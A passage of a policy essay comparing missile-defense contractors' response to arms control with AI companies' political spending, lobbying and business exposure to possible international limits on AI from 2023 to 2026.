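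The negotiators of 1972 may have been right not to ban the research. Neither side could have checked whether the other was obeying a ban, and a country that suspected secret work would have had a reason to do its own. The research also weakened the case for missile defense when it went badly, as it did with SDI's lasers. The limit on deployment lasted thirty years while research continued.

Cutting off the companies might not have prevented missile defense from returning either. AT&T, which had led the work on Safeguard, had no leading role in the revival. Other companies took its place when the government offered money. The Pentagon's research budget did more to preserve the field than the survival of any particular firm did.

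### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, was signed in 2010 and expired in February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep observing the main limits, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

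In September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). President Trump met Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits and no timetable, according to the Slovak blogger Nanias in *Šen-čen*. In none of these accounts do contractors help end the treaty. But the end of the treaty leaves the companies free of treaty limits on both interceptors and the long-range missiles meant to get past them, and Lockheed Martin makes both.

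### Golden Dome

On January 27, 2025, a week into his second term, Trump ordered a new national missile defense, which he soon named Golden Dome. His order called for interceptors in space that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release warheads and decoys. Stein and colleagues describe these interceptors as more or less Brilliant Pebbles, 35 years later. One large difference is that SpaceX and other companies have drastically cut the cost of reaching orbit through commercial work that no arms treaty covered.

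The defense still needs a large number of satellites because they keep moving, and most are out of range at any moment. Suppose that an enemy missile burns for 180 seconds and the defense needs 30 seconds to detect it and release an interceptor. An interceptor flying at 4 kilometers per second then has 150 seconds and can reach targets within 600 kilometers. A circle of that radius covers about one part in 450 of the Earth's surface, so the defense needs roughly 450 satellites to keep one within reach. Ten missiles launched together from the same area would require about 4,500. This calculation simplifies the model that Stein and colleagues use, which also accounts for latitude and the size of the launch area.

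The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put a system like the one in Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, 60 percent of it for the space interceptors. CBO's design needed 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains that each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years. The first set would therefore cost about $172 billion. If replacements cost the same, the Pentagon would spend roughly $35 billion a year to maintain that number. For a manufacturer, these recurring orders would be far more attractive than Safeguard's, which would have ended when the sites were complete.

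Trump put the cost at $175 billion, and the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, has since raised that estimate to $185 billion. Guetlein told lawmakers that outside groups reach "really large numbers" by multiplying the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The Pentagon's and the CBO's estimates may cover different systems and periods, and the Pentagon has released too little detail for a proper comparison. DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026) reports that even the CBO's more expensive version could not stop a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack.

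The contracts have drawn in companies that had no part in the fight over the ABM Treaty. In April 2026 the Space Force named 12 firms that would share up to $3.2 billion to develop prototypes of the space interceptors. According to DefenseScoop (2026), they included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and General Dynamics, but also SpaceX, the weapons start-up Anduril and smaller space companies such as True Anomaly. Payload, a space industry newsletter, reports that the Missile Defense Agency has made more than 2,000 companies eligible to compete for up to $151 billion of work on the wider program. Most may never win much, but for now each has a reason to want the program to continue.

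The way the Pentagon pays for prototypes could also make companies more determined to keep the program going. The first awards, in late 2025, were worth only about $120,000 each, according to a Pentagon presentation described in JNS's *US Space Force awards Golden Dome prototype contracts*. Executives estimated that building and testing one prototype would cost $200 million to $2 billion. The largest prize pool, for a successful test in orbit, was $340 million, to be split among the winners. A company that spends that much of its own money can recover it only if the government later buys interceptors.

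Golden Dome had money in November 2026, but its future was not secure. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the program had committed all of the nearly $25 billion Congress provided in 2025, and aimed for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035. For 2027 the Pentagon had requested only $398 million through the normal budget and hoped to get another $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. Senate appropriators said they supported Golden Dome but criticized this approach, and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the normal budget instead.

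Golden Dome's deputy director said in mid-November that she was not concerned about the temporary budget then in force. A week later, the White House told Congress that the program would need an extra $5 billion to continue production under another temporary budget, according to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026).

The companies have no guarantee of production orders either. On November 30, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* relayed that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX, General Dynamics and Turion Space from work on the interceptors' software after a first round of tests. SpaceX remained in the competition to build the hardware. Guetlein has said that he will not produce the space interceptors if they prove unaffordable. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are worried about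 the program's cost and doubt the need for it, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. No treaty now limits Golden Dome, but its suppliers depend on yearly budget votes like those that stopped Safeguard.

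## How AI companies have acted on limits, 2023 to 2026

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the 2026 congressional elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Corporations gave Frank Gaffney's Center for Security Policy, which pressed for missile defense, a little over $3 million in about fourteen years. But the AI money went into a dispute over who should regulate AI inside the United States. The public record contains much less about how the companies have treated proposals for limits between countries.

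A company's opposition to a state law does not reliably predict how it would respond to an international limit. A developer that objects to fifty sets of state rules may welcome a single federal law in their place. It may also oppose a federal limit because Chinese rivals would not have to obey it, yet accept the same limit in an international agreement that binds those rivals too.

### From a world agency to a national rulebook

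In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful AI models. The same month he published *Governance of Superintelligence* with fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect and audit any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. This was a proposal for an international limit, but it included no draft treaty or date.

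OpenAI's best-known lobbying in 2024 and 2025 concerned American law. In August 2024 it opposed state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill in California, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models, the most capable ones, instead. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then pending in the states, and warned that the American lead over China was narrowing. Its rival Anthropic was more open to regulation. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that lawmakers should start by requiring frontier AI developers to be transparent about their safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

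The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that a federal law preempting (overriding) state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

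Congress has so far refused to give the industry preemption. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump tried to act without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money.

Efforts to block state AI laws had mixed results. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In Connecticut, CCIA asked the governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

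The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years. The version they introduced on July 23 covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from adding obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

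On November 19, after the elections, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, an arrangement called floor preemption. If the federal law required one outside audit a year, for example, California could require two, which the July wording would not have allowed. The companies would therefore lose much of the uniformity they had asked for. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the beginning of December.

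### The argument about China

The industry argues that fifty sets of state rules would slow American developers and give China an edge, as Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November, when he said that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier".

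This argument assumes that a rule slows only the companies that must obey it. That is true of a Colorado law or an act of Congress, so the argument is a serious one against strict limits that the United States adopts alone. It does not work against an agreement that also binds China. Opponents of such an agreement need another reason, such as that China would cheat or that the leading country has more to lose from a freeze. Trump said in November that the United States was leading "by a lot", and it had also been far ahead in MIRVs during SALT I.

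Nvidia, one of the industry's most valuable companies, has also lobbied to supply China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let it sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, though none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. At the end of November, leaders of both parties wanted to tighten the restrictions through the yearly defense bill.

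Nvidia lobbied over an American export rule rather than an international agreement, but the episode shows that not every company in the industry is guided by fear of a Chinese lead. A chip maker profits from buyers in any country, while a model developer benefits when its rivals have fewer chips.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of super PACs did most of the industry's campaigning in 2026. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry had punished its critics in Congress. Public First formed some months later to oppose it. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

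| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation in place of state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
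| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, including a $20 million donation that Reuters reported in July. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic ruled out using its money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because paying for a movement's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, which can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors.

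Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million in public filings, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Some of the difference may have gone to other parts of its network.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He came second. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes his defeat to the industry's money, but his supporters spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future did. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry helped keep Bores out of Congress without getting an opponent of regulation elected.

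The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. That month, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

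The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. In the general election they largely withdrew from close races, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to those races. Sledge argues that they withdrew because they had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future says, in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, that money has more effect in primaries, when candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI. Both explanations could be true, but only unpopularity explains why Altman and Conway turned against the spending.

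Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, their largest sum on a close race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline," in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

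Leading the Future's record of 41 winners out of 48 is weak evidence of its influence, because most of its general election money went to safe seats. Some of the candidates it backed also do not share its aims. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors opposed. As with the defense donations Jarvis studied, the money may not change floor votes, but it may have bought access to lawmakers, which can help donors weaken a bill in private.

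None of the candidates in these reports ran for or against an AI treaty, so the November results measure anger about data centers, jobs and the industry's power. They are at most indirect evidence of how voters would respond to an international limit.

### Bills in the new Congress

The industry can still block federal legislation. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election. Even if all 56 Democrats support a bill, it needs four Republican votes to end debate and then the president's signature.

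Some pending bills go well beyond disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several others, including one that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

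These domestic bills also matter for international limits. If the United States agreed with China to restrict training, it would need legal power to stop American companies from exceeding the limit. If the companies defeat every bill that creates such a power, they will make an agreement harder to carry out, even if they never lobby against one.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They were worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research and speed it up unpredictably, so they asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare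 safeguards as automation accelerates*.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the workers as asking for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause. A company can support the request without accepting any particular restriction on its own work.

Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. This is lobbying for international coordination, although neither the statement nor Altman's remarks set out an agreement that a government could sign. The companies'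 private discussions with officials about particular international proposals are much harder to trace than their election spending, so they may have done more for or against such proposals than is publicly known.

The signers explained why a company might support a common limit but keep advancing its models until one exists. If Anthropic slows down alone, its rivals keep improving their models and take its customers, whereas no company falls behind if they all slow down together.

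That explanation makes the endorsements more believable, but it does not prove them sincere. A company that expects no agreement can praise the idea without risk to itself. Sincere and insincere supporters will behave alike until a government proposes an actual limit, with numbers and inspections, that the companies have to accept or resist.

### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

Amodei had been arguing for months that politics was too slow for AI. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree that needs a day to say hello to another tree. On September 12, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries.

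Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026). Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay that researchers would have to leave the "default path" if people were to keep control of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes no commitment by Meta from the essay.

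The proposal for evaluators was the only one that a company could carry out alone. Coordinating the pace of development would be a greater sacrifice for the leading companies, and praising the essay did not commit anyone to doing so.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and, for as long as the president cares about the accord, his anger.

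The accord could still be useful, because auditors who learn to examine a frontier developer would have experience that a later law or treaty could draw on. But the signers accepted no limit on computing power or capability, so even full compliance would not slow anyone down.

OpenAI's history also shows how little a public position binds a company. Brockman signed the 2023 proposal for an international inspection agency, but two years later he was funding a campaign against state AI laws in Colorado and New York. The proposal was a poor guide to OpenAI's politics, though Brockman may see no contradiction between supporting international oversight and opposing state laws.

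### The US–China dialogue

In September Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. On November 10 Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and would set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

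After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations would count as major.

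By early December the United States and China had announced no limit on training, computing power or capabilities, so AI companies had nothing in the dialogue to resist. Sharing test methods might even help them. Xi presented China as a champion of international cooperation on AI, but Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

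Trump was less absolute afterwards. He said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). A president who thinks this way may protect the companies from an international limit even if they don't lobby. Amodei had warned of something similar in January, when he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", Quartz reported.

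## Where the comparison with defense contractors holds and where it breaks

Missile makers sold to one government and spent mostly public money, whereas frontier AI developers sell to businesses and the public and spend mostly investors' money. These differences affect how hard an industry would fight a limit, sometimes in opposite directions. Anthropic provides the best evidence because it published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It has been friendlier to regulation than its rivals, so its finances are probably a better guide to the industry than its politics.

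### Customers

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. No customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together made up about 25 percent. General Dynamics got 90 percent of its sales from defense in 1997, so the Pentagon could put heavy pressure on it. No single customer has that much leverage over Anthropic, which makes the company's resistance to international limits stronger.

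Commercial revenue also makes it harder to win over AI developers with side payments. In 1972 the government could offer the military new weapons, and the firms that built them gained too. An AI developer with billions in commercial revenue has much less need for another government contract.

Anthropic's customers could become allies against a limit. By September 2026, more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 with the company over the previous year, including more than half of the Fortune 500. That is a wider network than most missile programs could build through subcontractors. But a subcontractor loses its work when a program ends, while these customers would lose only future improvements if a limit stopped the training of new models. Their loyalty is also uncertain, because many have no long-term contract and can leave at any time.

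### What a limit would take away

Martin Marietta lost few or no orders because of the INF Treaty, and the whole Pershing II program was worth only a few percent of its yearly sales. A limit on AI could affect nearly everything Anthropic sells, though the effect would depend on the kind of limit. Anthropic would lose little business from a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because it already forbids that use. Under a cap on training, it could keep selling its existing models, and if the cap also bound its rivals, none of them could release a better model that exceeded the cap.

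Growth would suffer more than current sales. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI systems help build their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. An agreement that slowed automated AI research would hinder that plan. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that investors put $81.3 billion into the share sale of November 19. They were surely paying for growth, since the company had made an operating loss in the first half of the year.

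So resistance should be stronger here too, at least to a strict limit. AI companies seem able to tolerate a short delay. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But a company that chooses when and how long to delay gives up much less than one that must obey a treaty.

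### Who would bear the loss

When the Pentagon cancels a contract for its own convenience, it normally pays for the work already done and the reasonable costs of winding up. The contractor loses future profit but gets back most of what it has spent. AI developers have no such protection. They reserve computing power years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use.

Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in contracts for computing power and other infrastructure. Some of these are conditional, and from 2027 Anthropic can leave a deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. The firmer part is about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

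Spread evenly, $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, and at the third quarter's pace it would be $67 billion a year. If a limit stopped its growth now, Anthropic could owe its cloud suppliers almost as much each year as it took in. Its cash and short-term investments, about $132 billion, would help for a while. Even so, no missile maker faced so large a threat from an arms control treaty.

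The suppliers also have an interest in whether AI is limited. Anthropic has promised $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computers. If it could not pay, these much larger companies would share the loss. They would have less reason to fight a cap on training, because the same chips can run existing models for customers, but a cap on total computing power would hurt them directly.

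Anthropic's ownership may slightly weaken its resistance to international limits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. The company must also balance its shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Its leaders could therefore accept a costly limit that outside shareholders disliked, but they might choose not to, since the founders are shareholders too.

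### Unity and election money

Missile makers competed for contracts but broadly agreed that the country should spend more on weapons, whereas AI companies disagree about the rules. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that slower development might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, while some developers want tighter controls on those sales. These divisions weaken the industry's resistance, because a senator who supports a limit can point to companies that say they want one. The divisions might shrink once governments propose specific numerical limits.

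The AI industry can spend more freely on elections than defense contractors can. Federal law bars companies with federal contracts from giving to federal campaigns, including super PACs, so weapons makers rely on lobbyists and on their PACs' limited donations. The ban also covers AI companies that work for the Pentagon, but their founders and investors can still give as individuals, and these donors have supplied much of the industry's election money. Few managers at Lockheed or Boeing could give $25 million. The AI industry therefore has a stronger means of resisting international limits, although the 2026 elections showed that voters may punish candidates for taking its help.

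### Substitution under a computing cap

If an agreement limited each training run to 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit would achieve after one year what took 3 × 10^26 operations at the start. After two years it would achieve what took 9 × 10^26, a ninefold increase in effective training power, even if every company obeyed the rule. SALT I had the same weakness because it limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

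The threefold rate is a reasonable assumption. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The last column of the table shows how low the cap would have to be after two years to cancel the gain.

| Halving time | Gain in one year | Gain in two years | Cap needed after two years |
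|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |

These estimates come from models released between 2012 and 2023, so the current rate could lie outside the range.

One answer is to lower the cap as algorithms improve, and Baker noted in 2023 that a computing threshold would ideally change in this way. Negotiators would have to agree on the rate of progress, which is hard to measure even afterwards, as the table shows. If the cap fell to a third of its level each year, after six years it would be 1/729 of its original level. Many smaller laboratories could then reach it, and inspectors would have far more sites to watch.

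Another option is to measure what a model can do. Baker gives the example of a rule that stops training when a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective test. This comes closer to the danger itself but is harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that INF inspectors could tell two similar Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can also miss one.

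Governments could also limit the total computing power a developer uses, including for experiments. That would slow the research that makes algorithms more efficient, and it would also restrict sales if it counted the computers that serve customers. Companies would probably resist a total limit much harder than a fixed cap on single training runs, which is the easiest of these limits for them to accept, partly because its effect fades quickly.

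### AI companies as defense contractors

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril had already formed partnerships with AI companies, so the two industries overlap. Anthropic's contract soon led to a dispute because the company, unlike missile makers, wanted to restrict how the Pentagon used its product.

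Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using any technology it bought for every lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries.

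Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin saw a contradiction in the government treating the company as essential and then as a threat. The military also kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* noted in March.

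Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On August 27 Lin struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that what mattered under the law was "what Anthropic does, not why". The ruling lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department but doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

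Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, the month by which the Pentagon had planned to move its classified AI work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On November 20, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still called the company a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

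Anthropic could afford to refuse. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in a single year, the money would have equaled about 0.6 percent of the company's recent annual revenue. But Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the contract. The Pentagon's power came partly from its influence over other companies, which had to keep Claude out of their military work. Anthropic also warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A mass market therefore makes it easier for an AI company to defy the government, but the company can still lose substantial revenue.

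The dispute also reverses the usual story of industry resistance, because the supplier wanted a limit and the military refused it. In 1972, too, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs, rather than any known company, demanded new weapons in return for supporting SALT I. The Pentagon might oppose an international limit on military AI more than its suppliers would, although the companies that replaced Anthropic now have some interest in keeping military use unrestricted.

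### AT&T or Lockheed

For an AI company with thousands of commercial customers, Lockheed is a poor model and AT&T looks closer. AT&T made most of its money from telephones, built missile defenses on the side, and by Halperin's account wanted the Pentagon's protection from an antitrust suit more than the profits from missile defense. Google and Microsoft fit this description fairly well, since both sell AI to the military but make most of their money elsewhere.

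The match is weaker for Anthropic, which resembles AT&T in its customers but Lockheed in its dependence on one field. The ABM Treaty ended a side business for AT&T without affecting its telephone business, whereas a strict limit on training would restrict Anthropic's main business. AT&T's calm in 1972 therefore suggests how a developer might react to a ban on certain military uses, but it is weak evidence of how one would react to a cap on its most advanced models.

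The antitrust suit against AT&T is a better guide than the ABM Treaty to how a commercial company resists a threat to its core business. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T fought for more than seven years. In 1981 the Pentagon urged the government to drop the case, much as Halperin's theory would predict. AT&T nevertheless agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies. It had a powerful ally in government but could only delay the breakup. AT&T fought mainly in court, where Anthropic also took its dispute, and a law that put an international limit on AI into effect could face similar delays.

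Breaking up AT&T required only American action, but a limit on AI could also fail because another country refused it.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Scholars have compared AI with nuclear weapons for years, but they have paid little attention to the companies that made the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four categories: early attempts at control, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. None of these categories is mainly about how an industry responds to limits.

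Hatz names Paul Scharre, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero among the critics who think nuclear weapons and AI are too different for the comparison to help. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI also changes quickly, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and software is harder to detect than a missile. In a 2023 article that Fujimoto and Benz summarize, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison added that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. They worried that those companies might undervalue national interests, but still recommended talks with China.

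Baker makes the best case for learning from nuclear inspections. Nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers shared those of their nuclear weapon bases, so having to reveal where data centers are would not be new. Strong inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones, so a modest early agreement could make a stricter one possible. Baker's main reservation was that governments cared less about the dangers of AI than about those of nuclear weapons, and would sacrifice less to verify an agreement.

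Other researchers apply the logic of nuclear controls without copying the institutions. Sastry and colleagues, in work that Hatz reviews, propose controlling advanced chips much as inspectors control uranium, because chips are physical and come from few suppliers. They also note that the comparison fails in part because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to find, and because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it without repeating the training.

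Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two things differ, because it can supply concepts, warn against policies that will not work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defense is convincing but incomplete, since a warning is only useful if someone has worked out which difference matters. The difference between software and missiles may be the important one for verification, but for industry resistance it is the role of private companies. Critics usually mention that role without asking whether it makes a limit harder or easier to pass.

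### China's companies and the Soviet ministries

Kissinger and Allison considered China the only other AI superpower, so an agreement would have to bind Chinese developers too. These developers differ greatly from the Soviet missile ministries. Alibaba and ByteDance are private companies with large commercial businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. They compete for customers, while Soviet plants received orders and materials through a state plan. Soviet weapons makers also had a representative on the Big Five, the body that prepared negotiating positions. No Chinese AI company is known to have similar representation, though Beijing reveals too little about its decisions for anyone to be sure.

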